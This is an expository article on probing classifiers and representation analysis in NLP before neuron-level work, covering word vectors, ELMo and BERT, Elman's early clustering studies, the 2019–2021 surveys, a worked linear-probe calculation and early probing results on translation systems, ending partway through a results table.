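# Probing and representation analysis in NLP before the turn to individual neurons

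## What a representation is and why researchers analysed it

A neural network for language turns words into lists of numbers and computes with those lists to produce an output, such as a translation or a missing word. A representation is the list that a network computes for a word or a sentence at some stage. Between about 2015 and 2021, researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds programs to handle human language, studied these lists to find out what networks had learned about grammar and meaning. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, call this work representation analysis. Most of it studied each list as a whole, and its main tool was the probing classifier, or probe, which Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes as a separate classifier trained to predict a linguistic property from a model's representations.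 The networks studied were translation systems and early language models, which were small by the standards of 2026.

### One sentence through a network

*On the Linguistic Representational Power of Neural Machine Translation Models* (Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues, 2019) uses the sentence "Obama receives Netanyahu in the capital of USA" as a worked example. A program could store each of the eight words as an entry number in a vocabulary list. Many NLP systems did this, but *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) points out that entry numbers don't reflect similarity between words, so "capital" is no closer to "city" than to "receives". A neural network instead starts by looking up a vector for each word, which is a list of numbers adjusted during training. Words that occur in similar surroundings tend to end up with similar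 vectors.

What happens next depends on the network. BERT, a language model that Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, built at Google, makes a convenient case because later sections return to it often. Its smaller version looks up 768 numbers for each word or word fragment and adds further numbers that mark the position in the sentence. The vectors then pass through 12 layers. A layer is one stage of computation: it takes the vectors of all the words from the stage below and produces a new vector for each word, again 768 numbers long. If $h_i^{l}$ stands for the vector of word $i$ after layer $l$, and the sentence has $N$ words, then

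$$h_i^{l} = f_i^{l}(h_1^{l-1}, \dots, h_N^{l-1}),$$

with $h_i^{0}$ as the input vector. The formula matters for one reason: from layer 1 on, the vector for "capital" can depend on every other word in the sentence.

Devlin and colleagues trained BERT to predict hidden words. If the hidden word is "receives", the network converts the layer 12 vector at that position into a probability for each of the 30,000 entries in its vocabulary. A good model should rate "receives" or "meets" well above "receive", since the subject is singular, and far above "capital".

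BERT computes 13 representations for each word, counting the input vector. The eight words therefore have 104 vectors, containing 79,872 numbers in total, if each word is a single entry in the vocabulary. Each number is the value of one neuron, which here means one dimension of a representation. These numbers must contain enough information to tell a singular subject from a plural one, or the model could not choose the right verb form, but nothing in the network labels what any of them represents.

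### Static and contextual vectors, and the models that produce them

The simplest models in this literature stop after looking up each word's vector. Mikolov and colleagues trained their word vectors, known as word2vec, by predicting words in ordinary text. In one variant, the model averages the vectors of the four words before a gap and the four after it to predict the missing word. In the other, called skip-gram, it uses a single word to predict its neighbours. The training included no labels for categories such as plurals or capital cities. Yet if one takes the vector for "biggest", subtracts "big" and adds "small", the nearest word is "smallest". On a test of 19,544 such questions, skip-gram vectors of 640 numbers gave the right word for 55% of the questions about meaning and 59% of those about grammar, with synonyms counted as errors. This was early evidence that a network trained only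 to predict words also learns grammar.

Word2vec's word vectors, also called embeddings, are static, meaning that a word has the same vector in every sentence. Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Deep contextualized word representations*, illustrated this limitation with the word "play". In GloVe, a widely used set of static vectors, its nearest neighbours include "game", "players", "football" and "multiplayer", but no words specific to the theatre. Peters and colleagues proposed ELMo, a model that computes contextual embeddings, which depend on the sentence. For "play" in a sentence about an actress signing up for Broadway, the closest match in their collection was another sentence about actors, and for "play" in a baseball report, it was a sentence about an athlete.

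Before BERT, contextual vectors came mostly from recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads one word at a time and combines that word's vector with the network's state from the previous word, so its state at "capital" can still reflect "Obama" five words earlier. The most common kind in the 2010s was the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which has gates that control how much of the old state is kept at each step.

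Neural machine translation systems joined two such networks, an encoder that turned the source sentence into vectors and a decoder that produced the translation from them word by word. At each step, a mechanism called attention gave more weight to some source words than to others. Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017), in *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, examined systems of this design. In their numbering, layer 0 is the word vector before any context enters, and layers 1 and 2 are the outputs of the two LSTM layers above it.

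ELMo has the same three levels. One LSTM stack reads from left to right and predicts the next word, and another reads from right to left and predicts the previous one. At each of two layers, the model joins the two vectors for a word into one. Peters and colleagues trained it on about 30 million sentences of plain text, far more than is usually available for translation systems, which need sentence pairs. Devlin and colleagues objected that ELMo only places two one-directional readings side by side. BERT instead uses transformer layers, in which each word's new vector draws directly on all the other words, so left and right context mix from the first layer.

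### Why the question arose

Statistical translation systems, which neural ones displaced, had separate components for word order, fluent output, word choice and inflection, as Belinkov and colleagues recount in their 2019 article. Researchers therefore didn't need a probe to find out whether such a system dealt with word order. Other NLP systems worked from features that people had designed, such as word classes or grammatical relations, and Belinkov and Glass (2018), in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, note that one could in theory inspect how much weight a model gave to each. They add in a footnote that this was not always feasible in practice, because some of these models had far too many dimensions to read, so even the older systems were not always transparent.

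An end-to-end network learns only from pairs of inputs and outputs, such as English sentences and their French translations. Any features it forms are stored in its vectors without labels. By 2017 such systems had matched or beaten the older ones, reportedly because they handled inflection better, as well as words that belong together but stand far apart. Yet Belinkov and colleagues opened their 2017 paper by observing that little was known about what these systems had learned.

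Researchers also hoped that analysing representations would be useful in practice. Belinkov and colleagues argued that developers who don't understand a network are left with trial and error. Belinkov and Glass list the usual arguments for interpretable systems, including accountability, fairness and safety, and the usual reply that performance matters more. ELMo gives some idea of the size of the practical benefit. Peters and colleagues combined ELMo's layers differently for each task instead of using only the top layer, which makes sense if different layers hold different information. This raised the score on a question-answering benchmark from 84.7 to 85.2. The gain was real but small, and most of the early work is easier to read as science than as engineering.

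### The properties researchers looked for

Researchers began to search representations for the features that engineers had once built by hand. In what follows, a property is whatever a probe has to predict. The example sentence appears below with three of the most common properties, following the grammatical analyses in the 2019 article by Belinkov and colleagues.

| Word | Part of speech | Syntactic relation | Semantic role |
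|---|---|---|---|
| Obama | proper noun | subject of "receives" | the one who acts |
| receives | verb | main verb | – |
| Netanyahu | proper noun | object of "receives" | the one affected |
| in | preposition | marks "capital" | – |
| the | determiner | belongs to "capital" | – |
| capital | noun | modifier of "receives" | location |
| of | preposition | marks "USA" | – |
| USA | proper noun | modifier of "capital" | what the capital belongs to |

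A word's part of speech is its class, such as noun or verb. "Play" can be either, so a static vector, which is the same in every sentence, cannot show which one it is in a given sentence.

Morphology is the inner structure of words, including endings and other changes of form that mark features such as number, case and tense. English has little of it, so researchers turned to languages such as German, Czech and Arabic. In the German version of the sentence, the tag for "empfängt" ("receives") marks a finite verb in the third person singular, present tense, indicative. Because these tags combine several features, there are many of them. The Arabic data in the 2017 study had 1,969 morphological tags, compared with 42 part-of-speech tags. Rich morphology also makes translation harder, because many forms of a word rarely occur. In a count cited by Belinkov and colleagues, a collection of 50,000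 sentence pairs contained only one form of the Czech word for "kneecap", and it took 50 million pairs to find them all.

A syntactic dependency is a link between two words, one of which depends on the other. "Obama" depends on "receives" as its subject, and "capital" depends on the same verb as a modifier of place, although three words separate it from the verb. A network whose input is a plain sequence of words is not given these links, so if its vectors reflect them, it learned them during training.

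Semantic roles specify "Who did what to whom", a phrase Peters and colleagues quote. In "Obama receives Netanyahu", the roles match the syntax because the subject, Obama, is the one who acts. In the passive version, "Netanyahu is received by Obama", they no longer match, because Netanyahu is the subject but Obama still does the receiving.

Several studies used tags that carry more information than part-of-speech tags. Semantic tags distinguish "Obama", a person, from "USA", a place, although both are proper nouns. Supertags from combinatory categorial grammar encode the phrases a word needs around it, which for "receives" are a subject, an object and a prepositional phrase. Belinkov and Glass cite work on much simpler properties, such as the length of a sentence or the position of a word in it.

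### A forerunner around 1990

The basic procedure is older than deep learning. In *Finding Structure in Time*, Elman (1990) trained a small recurrent network to predict the next word in a stream of 10,000 artificial sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate". He encoded each of the 29 words as a string of 31 digits, with a single 1 and the rest 0s, so the input did not indicate which words were nouns or which were alike. After six passes through the text, he froze the network's connections, ran the text through once more, and recorded the values of its 150 hidden units (internal neurons) at every word.

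In "Finding Structure in Time" (1990), Elman averaged the network's saved vectors for each word and grouped the averages by similarity. Verbs and nouns formed separate groups. Among the nouns, living things separated from objects, humans from animals, and food from breakable things. He then replaced "man" everywhere with an invented word, "zog", and ran the new text through the frozen network. The vector for "zog" was where the vector for "man" had been.

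Elman acknowledged a problem with this analysis in a footnote. The hidden units respond strongly to the preceding word, and nouns of one kind occur after the same sorts of words, so their averages might look alike even in a network that had learned nothing. As a check, he grouped all the individual occurrences without averaging, and every occurrence stayed on its own word's branch. This partly addresses the problem, but comparison with an untrained network would have been a more direct test. Probing faced a new form of the same doubt thirty years later.

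Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, had already trained a network of Elman's design on strings from an artificial grammar and clustered its hidden vectors. The clusters showed that the vectors held information about the whole path that had led to the current symbol. In a 1991 follow-up, Elman used a network with 70 hidden units to study sentences with relative clauses. He applied principal component analysis, which finds new axes through a cloud of vectors, ordered by how much the vectors vary along each. The second axis marked whether the subject of the main clause was singular or plural. For "boy who boys chase chases boy" and "boys who boys chase chase boy", the network's states stayed apart along this axis throughout the relative clause and came together at the main verb, once the subject's number no longer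 mattered.

That axis was a combination of many units. Elman took "distributed" to mean that the dimensions that matter to the task are spread across neurons in this way. He had already written in the 1990 paper that the whole pattern of activation carries the meaning, while a single unit may be impossible to interpret. This view fairly explains why later researchers began with whole vectors. Those who moved to single neurons assumed that it was incomplete.

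### Encoded, located, used

Elman's singular and plural subjects also show how easy it is to confuse three different claims. One is that the representation encodes a property, meaning that someone who had only the vector could tell, at least better than chance, whether the subject was singular. Most probing studies try to measure this.

Another claim concerns where the information is and what form it takes. It may be present in one layer and faint in the next. Within a layer, it may be localised in a few neurons or distributed over many. On roughly this basis, Sajjad and colleagues distinguish representation analysis, which studies how much knowledge a representation holds, from neuron analysis, which studies how that knowledge is structured inside it.

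Whether the model uses the information, in the sense that it affects the model's output, is a further question. Elman's 1991 network gave a reason not to assume that it does. The network's internal states distinguished the two relative clauses in "boy chases boy who chases boy who chases boy", even though predicting the next word did not require this distinction.

Belinkov and Glass describe a 2017 study by Vanmassenhove and colleagues, who trained a classifier to predict tense from a translation system's sentence vectors. The classifier was correct about 90% of the time, while the system's translations had the right tense only 79% of the time. This gap does not show that the decoder ignored tense, since most translations had the right tense and some of the loss may have come from elsewhere in the system. A correlation between vectors and labels cannot establish whether the decoder uses the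 tense information in the vectors. Testing that requires deliberately changing the representation and checking whether the output changes with it.

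## What the surveys of 2019 to 2021 covered

Researchers began to survey this literature while it was still growing quickly. In a 2019 journal survey, Belinkov and Glass tried to cover every way of analysing a neural network for language. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020) reviewed more than 150 studies of BERT alone. Two conference tutorials that year covered different parts of the field. *Interpretability and Analysis in Neural NLP* (Belinkov, Gehrmann and Pavlick, 2020), given in July, covered representations and tests of model behaviour. *Interpreting Predictions of NLP Models* (Wallace, Gardner and Singh, 2020), given in November, covered methods that explain why a model produced one particular output.

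*A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues, 2020) and *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2021) also covered explanations of single outputs. Belinkov's critical review, which a journal accepted in September 2021, covered only probing.

The surveys don't all have the same subject. A researcher studying representations might ask whether the vector for "Obama" encodes that the noun is singular, while someone trying to explain a prediction would ask which words in the sentence led the model to choose "receives" over "receive".

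| Work | Subject | Main divisions |
|---|---|---|
| Belinkov and Glass | All analysis of neural networks for language | Linguistic information; visualisation; purpose-built test sets; inputs altered to cause errors; explanations of predictions; other methods |
| Rogers and colleagues | BERT | Kinds of knowledge; where it is located; training; size and compression |
| Belinkov and colleagues (July tutorial) | Analysis of models | Representations; behaviour |
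| Wallace and colleagues (November tutorial) | Explanations of predictions | Influential parts of the input; triggers; influential training examples |
| Danilevsky and colleagues | Explanations of predictions | Types of explanation; ways to produce them; ways to display them |
| Sun and colleagues | Explanations of predictions | Explanations from training examples, from parts of the input, or from both |
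| Belinkov | Probing classifiers | Comparisons and controls; choice of classifier; correlation and causation; datasets and tasks; choice of properties |

### Studies of linguistic knowledge

Belinkov and Glass sort studies of linguistic information by the method used, the kind of information sought and the part of the network examined. In one of their examples, from 2016, Shi and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict syntactic properties from the hidden states of two translation encoders. Training a classifier in this way, or probing, was already the most common method, though different papers called it "auxiliary prediction tasks", "diagnostic classifiers" or "probing tasks". Some researchers used no classifier; Qian and colleagues, for example, measured how closely a recurrent network's activations followed a word's depth in the syntax tree. Most of this work was on word vectors,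 sentence vectors, recurrent states or attention weights. Few researchers had analysed convolutional networks, which read text through small sliding windows.

Belinkov and Glass concluded from these studies that networks learn a substantial amount about language, and learn frequent patterns better than rare ones. In a 2016 study by Linzen and colleagues, LSTM language models handled subject-verb agreement in many common sentences, but needed direct training on agreement for the harder cases. In a couple of other studies, networks developed their own tree structures for sentences while learning to determine whether one sentence follows from another. These networks did better than networks trained with linguists' trees, and the trees they developed did not resemble those of known linguistic theories. A network might therefore organise sentences in a way that a probe for standard categories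 would miss.

Rogers and colleagues surveyed work on a single model, BERT, which makes conflicts between results easier to see. They cite evidence that BERT handles subject-verb agreement correctly even in meaningless sentences, and even when another clause separates the subject from the verb. But they cite a 2019 study by Ettinger in which BERT's predictions did not change when she shuffled the words, cut sentences short or removed subjects and objects. Rogers and colleagues suggest that either BERT's knowledge of syntax is incomplete or BERT does not need it for its tasks. They think the second is more likely, because Glavaš and Vulić found that extra training in parsing (working out a sentence's grammatical structure) made little difference to BERT's performance on other tasks. This finding is weaker support than it seems, because extra training would also make little difference if BERT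 had already learned all the syntax those tasks require.

There is a similar conflict in the results on meaning. Probes for names of people, places and organisations score well on BERT's vectors. But when Balasubramanian and colleagues replaced the names in a coreference test, which asks whether two expressions refer to the same thing, 85% of the predictions changed. Tests of world knowledge also had mixed results. For some kinds of fact, BERT filled in blanks about as well as systems that draw on a database of facts. It could also supply the facts that people walk into houses and that houses are big, but it could not infer that houses are bigger than people.

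About half of the review by Rogers and colleagues covers how to train BERT better and how to shrink it. Some of this work also matters for analysis. Gordon and colleagues found that they could remove 30–40% of BERT's weights without harming its performance on later tasks. Given this redundancy, disabling one component may have no visible effect because another holds the same information. Rogers and colleagues raise this problem for studies that disable whole layers or attention heads, the units within a layer that weight words against one another.

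### Tests of behaviour

Belinkov and Glass also devote two long sections to methods that need only a model's inputs and outputs, or that use its internals only to construct better inputs. A challenge set is a collection of test sentences that isolates particular phenomena, which may be too rare in an ordinary sample of text. Sennrich built one for translation in 2017. He took correct translations, changed one feature of each by a simple rule, and checked whether a system gave the correct version a higher probability than the altered one. In the German version of the running example, such a pair might differ only in "empfängt" (singular) and "empfangen" (plural).

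Because a program generated the errors, Sennrich could produce close to 100,000 pairs. Linzen and colleagues extracted more than a million agreement examples from ordinary text, arguing that they needed that many to include enough rare cases. Sets written by hand usually contain a few hundred sentences but cover more varied phenomena, and one large test suite for translation covers 120 phenomena. A low score is hard to interpret because a system that fails on deliberately extreme sentences may still work well on normal ones. Belinkov and Glass suggest comparing the score with human performance on the same sentences.

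An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered as little as possible while still changing the model's answer. If $f(x)$ is the model's label for input $x$, the task is to find

$$\min_{x'} \lVert x - x' \rVert \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x') \neq f(x).$$

To fool an image model, an attacker can shift every pixel by an amount too small to see. Text cannot be changed this gradually, because there is no word a tenth of the way from "capital" to "city". The attacker has to decide what counts as a small change, and cannot simply follow the gradient, the direction in which the model's error rises fastest. Some researchers therefore shifted a word's vector and then looked for the nearest real word. Many others used typos and misspellings. People usually notice such changes, so Belinkov and Glass wanted more studies in which readers judge whether the altered text is still grammatical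 and close to the original.

These tests can reveal a failure without locating its cause. Belinkov and colleagues point out in their article on translation models that a challenge set may give useful results about the whole system but does not directly assess the representations.

### Explanations of single predictions

In 2019 Belinkov and Glass called this area relatively under-explored. Most of the methods they describe present part of the input as the explanation. For instance, Lei and colleagues trained a model to select fragments of a review that could justify its judgement of the reviewer's opinion. Belinkov and Glass objected that such explanations reveal little about what happens inside the network.

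The area grew quickly after that. In a blog post on the November tutorial, Wagner (2021) lists the questions it addressed: which parts of an input led to a prediction, which triggers always cause a particular prediction, and which training examples strongly influenced it. The presenters referred their audience to the July tutorial for probing and challenge sets. Danilevsky and colleagues at IBM wrote mainly for model developers. They described the techniques then available for generating and visualising explanations, because they thought gains in performance had made models less interpretable.

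Sun and colleagues give the training examples as much prominence as the input. Suppose a model labels a favourable film review as negative, and its developers want to know which training examples are responsible. They could remove one example, train the model again and see what changes, but they would have to repeat this for every example. An influence function estimates the effect without retraining. For a training example $z$ and a test example $x$, it is

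$$I(z,x) = -\nabla_{\theta} L(x)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla_{\theta} L(z).$$

$L$ is the loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on an example. The two gradients $\nabla_{\theta} L$ describe how the losses on $x$ and $z$ respond to small changes in the model's weights $\theta$, and the matrix $H$ describes how the average training loss curves around the trained weights. The result is the rate at which the loss on $x$ would change if $z$ counted slightly more in training. If $L(x)$ is the loss for the label the model chose, a negative value means $z$ pushed the model towards that label.

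For a model the size of BERT, inverting $H$ and checking every training example takes too much computation. Sun and colleagues describe a method that made the calculation 80 times faster, partly by searching only the training examples whose vectors are closest to the test example's. A simpler method, which doesn't use influence functions, stores a vector for each training example, finds the nearest neighbours of a new input, and reports how many of them have the label that the model predicted. Both methods compare whole representations without testing what linguistic information they contain.

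Sun and colleagues also separate joint methods, which train the interpreting component together with the main model, from post-hoc methods, which researchers apply after training. Probing in the sense of the previous section is post-hoc, and so are influence functions. Attention is a joint method because it is part of the model.

### Gaps that the surveys named

The surveys repeatedly complained that probing was not clearly connected to what models do. Belinkov and Glass objected in 2019 that researchers treated probing as standard practice without a theoretical foundation or enough evidence connecting the probe's task to the model's own. One reason for their concern was that Cífka and Bojar had compared several translation systems and found a negative correlation between translation quality and the scores of classifiers trained on the systems' representations. Rogers and colleagues wrote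 in 2020 that far fewer papers dealt with the knowledge BERT uses than with the knowledge a probe can find in it. In 2021 Belinkov still called this disconnect a main limitation, although he discussed several studies that had changed representations to test it and had not all reached the same conclusion.

The surveys also show little agreement on what counted as a good analysis. In July 2020, Belinkov and colleagues said in their tutorial abstract that the field lacked a common framework and methodology. Belinkov and Glass had found that researchers often judged visualisations by a few chosen examples, and that only a handful had asked people to evaluate them. Wallace and colleagues listed how to evaluate interpretation methods as an open problem. According to Belinkov, probing papers took a high score as a sign of a representation's "quality", "readability" or "usability", often without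 defining these terms.

Belinkov's review adds two problems with data. Different models are usually trained on different data, so one representation may score higher than another because of the training data and not the network's design. Researchers also have to choose a property before they can probe for it, and in practice they are limited to properties with labelled data, which often exist only in English. Belinkov and Glass had made a similar complaint about English, especially for challenge sets, and had asked for sets that test tasks other than translation and inference between sentences.

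Other gaps concern the models more than the methods. Rogers and colleagues asked for benchmarks that models cannot solve with shortcuts, tests across the full range of linguistic skills, and ways to teach models to reason with the facts they have. Belinkov asked whether the research had practical benefits and found few successes. In one, researchers redesigned a question-answering system based on the finding that lower layers deal mostly with local patterns. The new system's lower layers process the question and the passage separately, and only the higher layers combine them.

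### Did the earlier surveys leave out neurons?

Sajjad and colleagues justify their survey by saying that earlier ones concentrated on high-level representation analysis, which treats a vector as a whole. This describes some of them well. When Rogers and colleagues discuss where BERT holds its knowledge, they cover embeddings, attention heads and layers but have no section on neurons. Belinkov excludes interventions that do not involve a probe, and so leaves out 2019 studies of individual neurons by Bau and colleagues and by Lakretz and colleagues.

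Belinkov and Glass give some attention to individual neurons. Their first figure is a heatmap of a single neuron whose value depends on a word's position in the sentence, with red for positive values and blue for negative ones. They list NeuroX, a software tool that Dalvi and colleagues built to find and analyse individual neurons, mainly in translation systems. They also describe how Li and colleagues, in 2016, erased single dimensions of a representation and measured the change in the probabilities of the model's outputs. Information was more concentrated in individual dimensions in some word-vector models than in others, and it was spread more widely in the hidden layers than in the input layer. Li and colleagues were thus already studying whether information is localised or distributed, and they did it by changing the representation instead of training a probe.

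Belinkov and Glass cite work on whether people can interpret a single dimension of a word vector. In an intrusion task, a participant sees several words that belong together according to one dimension, plus one that does not, and has to pick out the intruder. If people can do this reliably, the dimension probably corresponds to something they recognise.

Belinkov and Glass's survey has no category for neurons. It puts the heatmap and NeuroX under visualisation, and the erasure experiments and intrusion tasks among methods that did not fit elsewhere. Sajjad and colleagues were therefore right about the emphasis of the earlier work, but readers could wrongly conclude from their claim that no survey had covered any neuron-level studies. The claim also doesn't fit the surveys of explanations, which are not mainly about representations.

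Sajjad and colleagues' reference for a survey of representation analysis is also a problem. In the preprint, they cite *On the Linguistic Representational Power of Neural Machine Translation Models*, the article by Belinkov and colleagues that supplied the Obama sentence. Sajjad and both colleagues co-wrote that article. Their reference list includes it twice, with different volume numbers, but omits the surveys by Belinkov and Glass, Rogers and colleagues, Danilevsky and colleagues, and Sun and colleagues.

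The translation article is broad, but it reports original experiments. Belinkov and colleagues probe their own translation systems for morphology, syntax and meaning. They compare layers, encoders with decoders, word input with character or word-fragment input, and bilingual with multilingual training. They review earlier analysis work in only a few paragraphs, which mention three neuron-level studies, then state that surveying the field is beyond the article's scope and refer readers to Belinkov and Glass. Sajjad and colleagues may have meant to cite that survey, but the article they cited does not support a claim about what earlier surveys covered.

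Sajjad and colleagues' own survey, which in its revised version includes papers from 2022, organised the field differently, treating visualisation, erasure and probing as competing ways to find out what a neuron does. They compare the methods by practical criteria, such as whether each one needs labelled data or a person to interpret the result, and whether it can handle a large number of neurons. They report that neuron studies still had no standard benchmarks, so even results on the same model were not comparable, and that most researchers still looked for categories defined in advance by people. Most studies also still did not test whether the model uses what its neurons encode. Of the main methods they compare, only ablation and attribution are tied to the model's predictions. Ablation changes a neuron's value and measures the effect, while attribution estimates how much each neuron contributed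 to an output.

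## How a probing classifier works

The studies that the surveys group under probing nearly all follow the same procedure. Belinkov set out a notation for it in his 2021 review. The probed model is a function $f$ that turns an input $x$, such as an English sentence, into an output, such as a French translation. Its representation of the input at layer $l$ is $f_l(x)$. The probe $g$ takes $f_l(x)$ and returns a guess at the property $z$, such as a part of speech. An experiment has five steps:

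1. Train $f$ on its own task and freeze its weights, so that nothing in the later steps can change them.
2. Collect text with a label for the property on every word. Either people wrote the labels, in which case researchers call them gold tags, or an automatic tagger produced them.
3. Run the text through $f$, record the vector of each word at layer $l$, and ignore the model's own output.
4. Train $g$ on the pairs of vectors and labels. The probe receives only the vector, without the word or the sentence it came from.
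5. Run $g$ on vectors from sentences it did not train on, and count how many labels it gets right.

Because the probe has no access to the sentence, it can distinguish the noun "play" from the verb "play" only if the vector contains some information about the context. The probe's task can differ from the model's. In Belinkov's example, the model $f$ classifies the sentiment of a text and the probe $g$ predicts parts of speech.

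Belinkov writes the final score as $\text{PERF}(g, f, \mathcal{D}_O, \mathcal{D}_P)$, where $g$ is the probe, $f$ is the model, $\mathcal{D}_O$ is the data used to train the model, and $\mathcal{D}_P$ is the labelled data for the probe. The score depends on all four, but papers tended to report it as a fact about $f$ alone.

### One prediction by hand

The simplest probe is linear. For each possible label $k$ it has a list of weights $w_k$, as long as the representation $h$, and a constant $b_k$. It multiplies each number in $h$ by the matching weight and adds up the results to get a score for the label. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

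$$p(z = k \mid h) = \frac{\exp(w_k^{\top} h + b_k)}{\sum_{j} \exp(w_j^{\top} h + b_j)}.$$

Suppose a model represents "receives" by the three numbers $h = (0.4,\ 1.2,\ -0.6)$, and the probe classifies the word as a noun, verb or preposition. The numbers in this example are invented, and the constants $b_k$ are zero.

| Label | Weights | Score | Exponential of score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
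| noun | (1.0, −0.5, 0.5) | −0.5 | 0.607 | 0.167 |
| verb | (−0.5, 1.0, 0) | 1.0 | 2.718 | 0.750 |
| preposition | (0, −0.5, 1.0) | −1.2 | 0.301 | 0.083 |

The score for "verb" is $-0.5 \times 0.4 + 1.0 \times 1.2 + 0 \times (-0.6) = 1.0$. The exponentials of the three scores add up to 3.626, so the probability of "verb" is $2.718 / 3.626$, or about 0.75, and the probe predicts "verb".

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the cross-entropy, which for $M$ labelled words is

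$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \ln p\big(z^{(m)} \mid h^{(m)}\big).$$

For "receives" the loss is $-\ln 0.750 = 0.29$. If the correct label had been "noun", the loss would have been 1.79. Each training step moves the weights of the correct label towards $h$ and those of the other labels away from it, in proportion to the error in each probability. One step with a very large step size of 1 changes the weights for "verb" to about $(-0.40,\ 1.30,\ -0.15)$. After the weights for the other two labels are updated too, the probability of "verb" rises to 0.865. The vector $h$ does not change, because probing updates only the probe's weights. Ordinary training would also pass the error back into the network and change $h$.

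Belinkov notes that one can also view training a probe as estimating the mutual information between the representation and the property, $I(z; h) = H(z) - H(z \mid h)$. Here $H(z)$ is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the vector, and $H(z \mid h)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. On average, a probe's loss on new text cannot fall below $H(z \mid h)$. A low loss is therefore evidence that the representation contains the information, while a high loss may only mean that the probe failed to extract it.

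### The first probes

Belinkov suggests that the first studies of this kind may be two papers from the same 2015 conference, both on static word vectors. One of them, *What's in an Embedding?* (Köhn, 2015), came out of work on parsing. Adding word vectors to a parser that had no morphological information had improved its accuracy by five to seven percentage points, but researchers had not examined what the vectors contributed. Köhn trained linear classifiers to predict up to seven properties of a word from its vector: its part of speech, gender, case, number and tense, the label of its syntactic dependency, and the part of speech of the word it depends on. He did this in seven languages, including Basque and Hungarian, with vectors from several training methods.

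Köhn also estimated the best score a probe could reach. The English verb "put" has the same form in the present and the past, so it has only one static vector, and a probe must give both uses the same tense. His approximate upper bound is the score from giving each word its own most frequent label in the training data, and his lower bound is the score from giving every word the most common label overall. The better vectors came close to the upper bound on all the properties. With 200 dimensions, four of the methods averaged between 80.4% and 82.4% across the tasks, and GloVe averaged 70.1%. The best vectors came from a method that learns from dependency trees instead of neighbouring words. An automatic parser produced those trees, so the training data already contained some of the syntax.

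Köhn chose a linear classifier partly because it gives each label a single convex region of the vector space. Suppose the probe assigns the label "verb" to two vectors, $x$ and $y$. A point between them has the form $(1-\lambda)x + \lambda y$, and because the scores are linear, each label's score at that point is the same mixture of its scores at $x$ and $y$. "Verb" has the highest score at both ends, so it also has the highest score everywhere in between, which makes its region convex. If the probe is accurate, the verbs must therefore lie mostly in one region. Earlier researchers had looked for such groups by clustering the vectors without labels. Their clusters matched parts of speech 85.8% of the time for vectors trained on a narrow window of neighbouring words and 81.1% for a wide one. Köhn's probe reached 94.4% for both, which suggests that the clustering had lost information the vectors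 contained.

In *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015) tested whether word vectors encode facts about places. They took 1,000-dimensional word2vec vectors for 260 countries and 1,645 cities and trained logistic regression models, which are linear probes, to predict entries in the database FreeBase. They split the data by country, so the probe had to predict every attribute of countries that were not in its training data. For yes-or-no attributes, such as membership of the World Bank, it was right 90% of the time, only slightly better than the 86% achieved by always giving the more common answer. The gap was much wider, at 0.51 against 0.13, on a measure that gives no credit for correctly predicting that an attribute is absent. For numerical attributes, the probe misplaced a country by 22% of the ranking on average, compared with 35% for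 guessing the mean.

A probe can succeed by inferring an attribute from other information in the vectors. The probe did well on countries' international calling codes but did worse than guessing the mean on their ISO numeric codes. Both are arbitrary numbers that rarely occur in news text, but calling codes follow geography (those beginning with 2 are in Africa, for instance), while ISO codes roughly follow the alphabet. A probe that could infer a country's location from its vector could therefore predict its calling code, even if the training text never mentioned the code. The vectors encode the calling code, but not as a separate fact.

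*Does String-Based Neural MT Learn Source Syntax?* (Shi, Padhi and Knight, 2016) tested translation encoders for both local syntax and the structure of the whole sentence, and found that they had learned some kinds of syntax and missed others. A follow-up, *Encodings of Source Syntax* (2020), compared recurrent translation encoders with a traditional parser based on a probabilistic grammar. The parser was less accurate overall, but it often did well on sentences where the encoders did badly. The follow-up takes this pattern, which is not visible in the average scores alone, as a sign that recurrent networks are limited in the kinds of syntax they can learn.

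### What translation systems learned about word forms

To study morphology, Belinkov and colleagues (2017) trained translation systems on TED talks, froze the encoders, and trained probes to predict part-of-speech and full morphological tags from the encoders' vectors. Their probe had one hidden layer of about 500 units. A linear probe gave lower scores but similar trends.

The largest effect in these experiments came from how the translation system reads its input. A word-based system looks up one vector for each word form, while a character-based system builds the vector from the word's letters, so it can use prefixes and endings. For encoders trained to translate Arabic into English, the probe's part-of-speech accuracy on gold tags was 80.31% with the word-based system and 93.66% with the character-based one. The character-based system also translated better, scoring 28.4 against 24.7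 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

The errors suggest that character-based vectors help by capturing prefixes and suffixes. In Arabic the definite article is a prefix, "Al-", and the probe on word-based vectors often confused nouns that had it with nouns that did not, a mistake that was rare with character-based vectors. Accuracy on plural nouns, which Arabic usually marks with a suffix, also improved a lot. For an Arabic–Hebrew system, character-based vectors raised part-of-speech accuracy by 14.3 points overall and by 37.6 points on words that had not occurred in training. The gain was smaller for common words, because the word-based system had seen enough examples of them to learn how they are used.

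The choice of probing data also affected the results. With tags from an automatic tagger instead of gold tags, the Arabic–English scores were 89.62% and 95.35%, so the advantage of characters shrank from 13 points to less than 6. The automatic tags were on the TED talks themselves, while the gold tags were on a separate collection of Arabic text, so unfamiliar words in that collection probably explain some of the larger gap.

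Belinkov and colleagues then compared the layers of a two-layer encoder. The table gives part-of-speech accuracy in per cent, using automatically assigned tags, for systems that translate into English. Layer 0 is the input vector.

| Source language and input | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| German, words | 91.1 | 93.6 | 93.5 |
| German, characters | 92.0 | 95.2 | 94.6 |
| French, words | 92.1 | 95.1 | 94.6 |
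| French, characters | 92.9 | 95.9 | 95.6 |
| Czech, words | 76.3 | 77.0 | 75.7 |
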